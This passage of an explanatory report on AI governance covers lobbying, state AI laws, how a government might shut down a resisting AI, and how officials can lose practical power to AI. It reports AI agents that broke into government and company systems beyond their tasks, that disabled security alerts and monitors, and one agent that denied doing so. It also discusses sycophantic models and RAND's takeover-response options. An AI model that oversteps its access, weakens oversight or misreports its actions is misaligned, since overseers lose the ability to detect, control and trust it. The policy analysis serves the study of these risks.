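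### A delay in Europe and tax breaks elsewhere

The European Union has delayed parts of its AI Act, its main law on the technology. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, replied that there would be no pause. In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and later for AI built into some regulated products.

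The delay clearly contradicted what the Commission had said four months earlier, and companies had asked for it. But no public evidence shows that any commissioner gained from it. The Commission said that the technical standards companies would need to comply were not ready, and the standards bodies had in fact missed their deadline. Many of the companies that asked for the delay, such as Airbus, mostly use AI and do not sell it. The delay was a success for lobbyists, but a cautious regulator might have made the same decision without them.

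Governments in poorer countries often have less bargaining power. *AI's Political Impact* describes a hypothetical minister who must choose between buying AI from a few foreign suppliers, which is quick but leaves her country dependent on them, and trying to build it at home, which is expensive. The paper warns that generous incentives for AI investors can strain public budgets, and that close ties between governments and AI firms can reduce what the public gets in return.

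Suppose a minister offers a data centre $20 million a year in tax relief. If it employs 100 people, each job costs the public $200,000 a year. The minister might have taken a bribe, matched a neighbouring government's offer, or hoped that other employers would follow. The size of the tax break alone doesn't show which explanation is right. An auditor would want to know whether she consulted the finance ministry, whether other companies could get the same terms, and what she did after leaving office.

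### States that regulated anyway

American states have passed laws that bind the largest AI developers, despite opposition from much of the industry. The details below come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
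| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to those in New York and California, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Unlike the accord, these laws give public officials information and the power to punish. If a problem found by an auditor led to a serious incident, the company would have to report the incident. Legislators who sponsor such laws take a political risk, as Bores found when Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

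The laws are still fairly mild. A first violation in New York can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the law's $500 million threshold. The legislature first passed a version with fines of up to $10 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes. The passage of California's law was also not a defeat for every AI company, since Anthropic had endorsed it.

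Congress has also refused the industry a major favour. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Senators of both parties had reasons to protect their states' powers, and the vote came before the AI super PACs existed. A new attempt to override state laws would be a good test of whether the super PACs' money has influenced Congress. If a senator who voted to protect those laws in 2025 received the industry's help and then voted to override them, that would suggest it had.

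Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued it in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states. The courts have not yet decided the cases.

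The test for capture also applies to state attorneys general, most of whom are elected and can improve their chances of becoming governor by suing an unpopular company. But such lawsuits are at least consistent with what most voters seem to want, and the attorneys general have to prove their accusations in court. The suits and the state laws show that AI companies have not captured American government as a whole, even if they have unusual influence in the White House.

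### The race with China

Officials who resist regulation often say they fear that China will overtake the United States, a reason unrelated to donations. In *The AI Balance of Power*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal argues that American policymakers should work closely with the leading AI companies and regulate in a way that supports innovation. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing cluster performance, compared with 15% for China. If AI starts to speed up its own development, even a temporary delay could make a country lose its lead.

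Segal also warns that AI companies understand their technology much better than regulators do and that their power increasingly rivals that of states. He thinks the United States lacks a stable balance between the companies and the state, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI. An official could reach Segal's conclusions about regulation without taking money from anyone.

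An official who gains nothing personally from AI companies could still be under their influence. A minister who learns about AI mainly from the companies that sell it may sincerely come to share their fears and preferred remedies. Asking about private gain would not reveal this kind of capture. It would be better to check whether officials also hear from people who know enough to challenge the companies' claims, such as the government's own engineers.

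Fear of China also supports some decisions better than others. It is a reason to build data centres quickly, but it is less consistent with selling advanced chips to a country that previous officials thought might pass them on to China. In October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Someone who distrusts China might well refuse to cooperate, though an agreement that both sides could verify would make slowing down less risky for both.

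The race also doesn't justify keeping audit reports inside the companies. An auditor could send a copy to a public agency in very little time, without slowing the training of a model. An official worried about Chinese spies would have good reason to want that copy, because the same weak controls that let a model break into other systems might also let someone steal the model.

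## Could a government shut down an AI system that resisted?

A public agency could learn from audit reports that an AI system is dangerous, but it would still need a way to stop it. This is easy when the operator wants to shut the system down and the system doesn't resist. It is much harder if the system hides its activity, copies itself to other computers or runs essential services.

Gruetzemacher (2026) says in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the right response depends on whether people can still regain control. If they can, responders should try to contain and neutralise the system. If they can't, only earlier preparation can help, most importantly reducing what an AI system can attack.

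To shut a system down, a government has to notice the problem, identify the system responsible, find the computers it runs on, gain legal authority over them, cut the system off, and confirm that no copy remains. If each step had an independent 90% chance of success, all six would succeed about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Officials can repeat a step that fails, but every attempt gives the system more time to spread.

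### Noticing the problem

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

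The Australian government apparently did not notice the breach. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff found the message about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

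The email therefore came 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 of those days. The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, deleted data or kept its access, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said officials did not believe it had seen personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But an agent trying to do damage could have done a great deal in 83 days. Görgen adds that OpenAI left the case off a list of incidents it published a few days after sending the email.

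During the summer, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026). OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the agents reached only public information, including Census Bureau data, and did not use SEC credentials or change anything.

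Accounts differ on who noticed first. OpenAI said it made the discovery during its own review, while Görgen credits Transluce, an independent research lab. Huamani and Burke report that Transluce found new details on the open web about agents that someone had already identified, and took those details to OpenAI. None of the three credits the agencies with noticing first.

A well-defended organisation can contain an attack by AI agents. In July, agents from OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers to download. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, largely with its own AI-based defences, and disclosed it on 16 July. A government could buy similar defences, but it would have to install them on thousands of obscure systems, such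 as statistics portals.

Agents can also weaken the systems meant to catch them. On 3 October, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team while repairing a testing system. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a monitor from a program and then denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI published the cases on 20 October, about two weeks after they were discovered.

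Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that both cases arose in internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe. AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. The company thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, an agent trying too hard to finish its task, but it has no satisfying explanation. The motive makes little difference to detection, because a security team that gets no alert can't warn a regulator.

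People can weaken monitoring too. Görgen cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees warned managers, months before the Hugging Face hack, that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

A year earlier, RAND, an American research organisation, had pointed to some of these weaknesses in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The report found that governments depend on developers' own tests and monitoring, which outsiders rarely check, and that models may behave differently when tested. Governments and companies had not agreed on which warning signs mattered or how serious an incident had to be to count as an emergency. The report recommended a shared definition of loss of control, compulsory reporting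 and protection for whistleblowers. A law requiring companies to report incidents within days would have shortened the Australian delay, but only the part after OpenAI noticed the incident.

### Identifying the system and finding its computers

A government that notices an attack may blame the wrong attacker. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the president's most senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. They learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were responsible and were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide. RAND concluded that identifying the attacker correctly was essential to the international response. For example, wrongly blaming China in the first week might lead to a military crisis with a country whose help the president needed.

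Intelligence agencies can trace attacks, and courts can order internet companies to hand over their records. The developer's help may be more useful than either, because the developer can compare an intrusion with its own agents' logs. OpenAI traced the Medicare breach this way. The method fails if the agent has left the developer's computers, or if several companies' agents behave alike. Transluce also found suspicious activity on websites of the Justice Department and five American states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

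The government would next have to find where the system runs. The largest models need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use huge amounts of electricity, so planning offices and power companies already know where most of these buildings are. Somani and colleagues want governments to track computing resources more closely. However, companies run their popular models in several data centres at once, and an agent could rent space in another under a false name.

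Small models may soon be much harder to find. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe experiments at Anthropic which suggest that small models could be months away from copying themselves between cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. They would spread slowly, perhaps taking days to double in number, but there would be no central switch to turn them off. A model small enough for an oven would be much less capable than the best models in a data centre, so it could be a lasting nuisance but would be unable to plan a war or run a ministry.

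### Gaining legal authority

Officials who find a server usually need a court order to switch it off, and a judge can authorise action against many computers at once. In 2021 a US court let the FBI remotely delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned email servers before contacting their owners. Human hackers had installed that code, and it didn't resist deletion or move to other computers.

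Emergency powers are faster. An American law from 1934 lets the president close or take over communications facilities during a war or under threat of one. Congress wrote it with telegraphs and telephones in mind, so a court might have to decide whether it covers a data centre and whether a misaligned AI amounts to a threat of war. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that a Chinese national emergency plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. This makes AI something for the authorities to watch for, but the listing doesn't by itself identify which machines an official should turn off.

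Governments can also pressure a company without a law that specifically covers shutdowns. In June 2026 the US government restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model over cybersecurity concerns and then allowed some American companies to use it, according to OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was a known company with US offices and good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the government. The same pressure would have no effect on a copy of the model that nobody admitted to running.

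Legal authority can fail because it comes too late, covers the wrong place, or rests with someone who doesn't want to use it. A judge may want more proof than investigators have. A data centre's owner may sue. A leader who has made a private bargain with the AI may refuse to sign the order. Experts also aren't confident that new laws would help. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports a three-round survey of 24 American specialists on 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The specialists doubted that most were feasible or desirable, and their doubts grew with each round. However, they answered in early 2025, before AI agents had broken into any of the systems described here.

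### Cutting it off and checking for copies

The simplest way to stop a model is to have its developer do it. OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks in 2026 and put a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that unreleased models had shown "various degrees of misalignment". So a company can stop a model on its own servers, at least if the model doesn't resist.

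If the developer refuses to shut the system down, or no longer controls its own computers, the government can order the power company to disconnect the data centre. Large data centres have backup generators that may run for a day or more, so police would probably have to go in as well. Governments can also stop the supply of new chips. This limits how much an AI system can grow over several years, but the chips it already has will keep working.

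Stopping an AI system doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, warns that an agent may finish an action before a monitor detects a problem, and that stopping the request does not reverse the action. If an agent changed a ministry's passwords before it was shut down, officials would still be locked out afterward.

The last step, making sure that no copy survives, gets much harder as the number of possible hiding places grows. If investigators have a 99% chance of finding each copy, they have a 97% chance of finding them all when there is one in each of three data centres, but only a 5% chance when there is one in each of 300 office networks (0.99³⁰⁰). One missed copy could be enough for the system to spread again. If the number of copies doubled every three days, there would be about 1,000 within a month.

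Software much simpler than an advanced AI has survived determined attempts to remove it. Conficker, a self-copying program that appeared in 2008, infected millions of computers. Security experts around the world worked together to cut it off from its makers, yet it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines years later. An advanced AI might be able to invent new ways to hide, which Conficker could not. But Conficker took up very little space, while a capable AI model is an enormous file that needs powerful chips to run at a useful speed.

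### Three cases compared

The table applies the six steps to a model on its developer's known servers, to agents that have reached other organisations' systems, and to a model whose weights are in a country that refuses to help.

| Step | Developer's known servers | Other organisations' systems | Uncooperative country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The developer's monitors may catch it, if they are still on | A victim or outside researcher may notice, perhaps months later | Foreign intelligence may notice, perhaps only after an attack |
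| Identify the system | Company records show which model it is | Investigators must match victims' records with developers' | Several groups may be running altered copies |
| Find where it runs | The company has the addresses | Every organisation must search its own network | Satellites can spot large sites but not small ones |
| Gain legal authority | A domestic court or emergency order is enough | Officials may need orders covering many owners and countries | The host government has to agree |
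| Cut it off | The developer stops it, or police cut the power | The developer stops the agents, and victims remove what they left | Other states must persuade, pay, sanction, sabotage or attack |
| Confirm no copy remains | Inspectors check backups and recent transfers | Investigators check every system the agents reached | Nobody can confirm it without inspections |

Stopping a model on known servers is far easier than stopping one on unknown servers, because one government has authority over the buildings, the electricity and the people who run them. If an order to the company fails, officials can try to cut the power the same day. They also have few places to search for copies, unless the model has already sent its weights elsewhere.

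When an agent enters another organisation's systems, the model itself is often still running on computers its developer controls. The agent in the Medicare portal was presumably running on OpenAI's computers and only sending instructions to Australia, so OpenAI could have ended the intrusion by stopping the agent, if it had noticed. If an agent copies its weights to the computers it enters, the developer can no longer end the intrusion this way.

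When another country holds the weights, every step from gaining legal authority onwards depends on that country's government. That government may be using the model in its own army, or may think the shutdown request is a rival's trick. If the country has nuclear weapons, bombing its data centres could start a war worse than anything the AI has done so far. Even after a successful attack, the attacker would not know whether someone had already carried the weights out on a few storage drives. The host government might agree to inspections in return for something valuable, but the outcome would then depend more on diplomacy than on any power to shut the system down.

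### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do quickly and alone against an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. It considers nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown and AI built to fight the rogue AI. It deliberately excludes more limited measures, such as cutting power to individual data centres, which would usually do less damage.

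A government could try to disable an AI system by detonating nuclear weapons high above the ground, since each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. The strongest effects of one explosion cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A metal-clad building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Nobody can know how well the plan would work without trying it.

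The damage to people would be more certain. The pulses could bring down power grids and telephone networks, which survivors would need if the AI came back from a backup or continued with shielded robots. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks using the pulses could make sense only if the AI threatened the survival of the government or of humanity, and even then the conditions for success would be extremely hard to meet.

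Shutting down the internet would be a less violent option. The United States might have some success by disabling the directory that converts website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level are headquartered there. But local copies would keep much of the directory working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The government could instead try to stop the world's largest network operators from passing on traffic, but many of them are outside its control. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,500 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and some traffic would still get through by satellite and private lines.

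An internet shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the control systems of power stations and factories. Even if it worked, it would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise this without the internet.

Vermeer considers counter-AI relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. One design, which the paper calls "digital vermin", would copy itself across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI and delete it. Such programs would damage less equipment than a nuclear pulse, but they might disrupt the computers they entered and could themselves escape control. Tight restrictions would make them safer but might leave them too weak to defeat the rogue AI. A built-in off switch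 would also make them safer, but the rogue AI could find it and use it. A hunter/killer AI would have an advantage in computing power, because a government could give it entire data centres while the rogue AI would have only the computers it could steal.

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing on joint plans before a crisis. He deliberately assumes a hard case, in which the AI has already spread worldwide and can survive without human maintenance. His conclusions are therefore little help in judging whether a government could stop a system in one building.

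### Would a government dare to cut the power?

One reason to think a government would win is that AI depends on buildings, electricity and chips that people control. AI systems can't yet repair an electrical transformer or stop a soldier from pulling out a cable, and Steckler's point about guarded, offline military equipment also applies here. A government therefore has an enormous advantage if it acts before the AI has robots, copies abroad or powerful allies.

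However, the data centres running the AI may also serve hospitals, banks and armies. Cloud companies rent computing power to thousands of customers, so disconnecting one data centre to stop the AI could also halt payments and cut off access to patient records. A smaller disruption of this kind happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, even though it was not an attack and engineers knew the cause within hours.

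A simple calculation shows how this dependence could make officials hesitate. Let *p* be the chance that the system really is dangerous, *L* the loss it would then cause, *s* the chance that a shutdown works, and *C* the damage done by the shutdown itself. Shutting down is worthwhile on average if

*psL* > *C*

or

*p* > *C*/(*sL*)

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that the AI could cause $1 trillion of damage and a shutdown has a 50% chance of preventing it. If the shutdown costs $20 billion, officials should act once they think there is more than a 4% chance that the AI is dangerous. If hospitals and banks come to rely on the same data centre and the cost rises to $200 billion, the threshold becomes 40%. Officials would then want much stronger evidence, and while they waited for it the AI could copy itself, which would make a shutdown less likely to work and raise the threshold again.

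An AI that threatened everyone's life would justify almost any shutdown, because *L* would be immense. But its first harmful acts might look no worse than the Medicare breach, and few ministers would disconnect a hospital over an intrusion that had exposed no patient records.

Governments can reduce *C* in advance by keeping emergency services on separate computers, making hospitals practise working offline, and requiring data centres to be able to disconnect one customer without disconnecting the rest. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life as agents spread through the economy. That would make these preparations useful even if no AI ever tried to take over.

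Some researchers hope to go further and protect essential systems so well that even a superintelligent AI couldn't do much harm. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about this. The approach is attractive because the same defences would work against an AI pursuing its own aims, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power, and even against a model whose weights anyone could download. But defenders would have to protect a whole country's infrastructure, including neglected public websites, from an attacker that needs to find only a few weak points. Separate backups are a more modest goal. If a hospital can manage for a week without its usual data centre, officials have a week to cut the power, look for copies and start rebuilding.

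## Could a government take back work it had handed to AI?

A hospital can manage for a week without its usual data centre only if its staff remember how to run a ward on paper. Tax offices and benefits agencies depend on their staff's knowledge in the same way. After relying on an AI system for ten years, a government might have nobody left who could do the work, even if the system never hid, copied itself or resisted a shutdown. The government might also not realise how much control it had lost.

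### Keeping the title but losing the power

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how officials could lose practical power to AI while every law and job title stayed the same. Niu separates *auctoritas*, the right to make a decision, from *potestas*, the practical ability to govern, which depends on handling information. A minister with no time to read the files keeps only the right to decide, while most of the practical power passes to whoever prepares the files. Niu expects governments to let this happen willingly, because AI can process far more paperwork than officials can.

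Checking an AI system's work properly often means doing much of it again. Suppose a benefits officer receives 200 draft decisions in an eight-hour day and needs half an hour to check one against the original documents. She can check 16 and must sign the other 184 unchecked. If four of the 200 contain serious mistakes, she has about a 71% chance of finding none of them.

Some systems also tend to tell people what they want to hear. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Niu cites research showing that the resulting models often agree with users who are wrong. Niu compares this with an episode at the Qin dynasty court in 207 BC, when the chancellor, Zhao Gao, presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, and he secretly prosecuted those who said it was a deer. After that, officials were too frightened to contradict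 him.

An AI system can also gain influence by choosing what officials see. A ministry's AI assistant might pick five documents out of a million to summarise, and the official who reads the summary won't know what it left out. Tang dynasty emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages because the civil service was slow, and the eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports reached the emperor first. Niu's modern example is the Dutch tax authority, whose software flagged some parents on childcare benefits as likely fraudsters, partly because they had a second nationality. Case officers could in theory clear a family, but in practice the flag led to harsh enforcement and debt collection.

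Finally, whoever drafts a decision can end up making it. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 so that he could govern alone, but no one person could answer all the letters from the provinces. Secretaries began attaching slips with proposed replies, which the emperor approved in red ink. An emperor could always refuse a proposal, but then he had to work out a better reply himself. According to the dynasty's official history, emperors approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

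These stories show that a ruler can lose power to an assistant without losing the throne, but they are weaker evidence about AI than they first seem. The Qin courtiers lied about the deer out of fear, not because the truth was hard to check. Zhao Gao soon forced the emperor to kill himself, which makes the case more like an ordinary coup. The Tang eunuchs controlled palace troops as well as messages.

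The Ming secretaries' work is the closest parallel to AI drafting decisions for an official to approve, but Ming history shows that a ruler could take power back. Zhang Juzheng, the most powerful of the secretaries, dominated the government during the Wanli Emperor's childhood. After he died in 1582, the emperor stripped him of his honours, seized his family's property and dropped many of his policies. The emperor could do this because plenty of other officials knew how to run the empire and were glad to see Zhang's faction fall. A government that had replaced its whole secretariat with software would have no such officials.

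Niu also looked for signs of the trap in data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. When a country improved its online public services, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure there the following year. An increase of 0.1 on the United Nations' index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. This could mean that efficient administrations deal with failures before the public hears about them or that they have fewer failures, and Niu accepts that the data can't show which. The estimate is imprecise, a stricter version of the test used only six countries, and the index covers all online services, whether or not they use AI.

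### Satisfied citizens who feel less in control

Voters could press a government to take work back from AI, but they may not want to while the service is good. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested how people in Britain react to AI in tax offices, welfare agencies and bail decisions. The analysis covered 1,198 people, who each read three short descriptions, one for each kind of work. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work. Others had AI doing it and explained the benefits, and the rest also warned that the government could become dependent on AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

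People who read only about the benefits trusted the government more than people who read about human officials (an average of 3.71 versus 3.21), but felt less in control, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The warnings had much larger effects. Among people who read about dependence, average feelings of lost control rose from 4.14 to 5.43, and the share who felt a lack of control rose from 45% to 82%. All three warnings also lowered trust below its level among people who read about human officials, and about two-thirds of the people who read the warnings wanted the state to use less AI.

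Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government automates a service, people like the results, and it automates more. By the time most people learn about the drawbacks, the government may have lost the staff it would need to change course.

The experiment measured how people felt about imaginary services minutes after reading about them, so it doesn't show how voters would react over several years. No group read a matching warning about human officials, who can also be slow, biased and hard to challenge. Some of the large drop in trust could therefore come from reading bad news about the government, whether or not it involved AI. Bad news doesn't explain the smaller effect as easily, because people who had read only good news about AI still felt that they had lost some control.

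### Robodebt: five years to stop a simple sum

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a government can keep running a system it could turn off at any time. The benefits agency tested the scheme in 2015 and launched it nationally online in 2016. Its software compared the income people on benefits had reported every two weeks with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. To compare them, it divided the yearly income by 26, as if people had earned the same amount every two weeks.

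Suppose a man worked for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight, and honestly claimed unemployment benefit for the other half. The software would spread his A$26,000 of earnings over the whole year as A$1,000 a fortnight, so he would appear to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when he was out of work. If he couldn't prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from five years earlier, the agency would tell him to repay the benefit.

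Staff used to investigate such differences themselves, often by contacting employers. After automation, the agency could send about 20,000 letters a week, as many as it had once sent in a year, and claimants were left to do most of the checking.

The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, not on an average. Government lawyers warned of this in late 2014, before the scheme began, but the proposal that went to cabinet said the law didn't need to change. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, so no higher court examined the question, and the agency kept using averages. In 2018 an outside law firm reached the same conclusion as Carney in a draft that officials never asked it to finish.

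The government backed down only when claimants took it to the Federal Court. In September 2019 its Solicitor-General advised that the method was unlawful. In November it stopped raising debts based on averages alone and, eight days later, conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, nearly five years after the first legal warning.

A royal commission explained in 2023 why officials had continued the scheme. The government had included more than A$1 billion of expected savings in its budget, and ministers wanted to look tough on welfare fraud. Some senior officials preferred hiding the legal problem to bringing ministers bad news. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and some families told it that the debts had contributed to relatives' suicides.

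In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million. It later agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 agreed to another A$475 million. These sums total about A$1.3 billion, before legal and administrative costs. The refunds returned people's own money, but the compensation and the cost of building and dismantling the scheme were losses to the public.

Niu is only partly right that Robodebt's software shielded the cabinet from the effects of its policy. The system did make debts hard for poor people to challenge, but newspapers were reporting many complaints by January 2017, and officials, rather than the software, held back the legal advice.

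Robodebt was also simple automation, not modern AI. Anyone with a calculator could check its method, the agency controlled its own software and records, and many of its staff knew how to investigate a debt properly. The scheme is therefore not evidence of how hard it would be to understand or replace an advanced AI system. It does show that a government can take years to stop an automated system even when stopping it is technically trivial. With advanced AI, technical difficulties would add to that delay.

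### The Pentagon replaces Claude

In 2026, the US Defense Department's leaders badly wanted to get rid of one of its AI suppliers, Anthropic, and had to find out how quickly they could. In late 2024, Anthropic had become the first AI company approved for use on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Until early 2026, its Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running there. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025.

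Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such wording, and the company refused. The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't be able to restrict lawful military operations. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Amodei replied that the two bans concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

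On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and said no military contractor could do any business with it, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth also gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

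The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order blocked the wider punishment but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

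On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the military considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling threatened every defence contractor (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

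The military replaced Claude while the dispute was still in court. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on the secure networks, told Scientific American that changing the model itself was simple. Replacing everything built around it took longer, because staff had to disconnect each link to other software and the new models needed security approval. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there could take months. She also worried that people who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would keep looking for the same mistakes when the new model made different ones.

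The Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran even after Trump's ban, according to *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). This suggests commanders couldn't easily do without it, though the ban allowed months for a phase-out.

On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the move was complete. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that relying solely on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, a senior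 Palantir executive, said the change had not affected operations. However, Palantir sells the system that had used Claude, so it has an incentive not to report problems.

The world's richest military took about seven months to drop an AI supplier that it had depended on for little more than a year. That is reassuring for governments that fear a company could exploit their dependence on it, but the conditions were unusually favourable. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. By 31 August, the Pentagon's separate AI portal for everyday work offered ChatGPT and Grok as well as Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Kahn described Claude as more like a chatbot that summarised information than an agent, and said it had no connection to weapons. Anthropic also said it wanted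 a smooth transition, whereas a hostile supplier might have cut off its service on the first day.

The Pentagon also gave the work to other companies' AI rather than taking it back, so the episode provides little evidence about whether people could have done it instead. A government's ability to drop a supplier quickly is also not always good for the public. A company that refuses to help with mass surveillance somewhat limits what officials can do, but they can escape that limit if they can replace the company within months.

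### What taking the work back would cost

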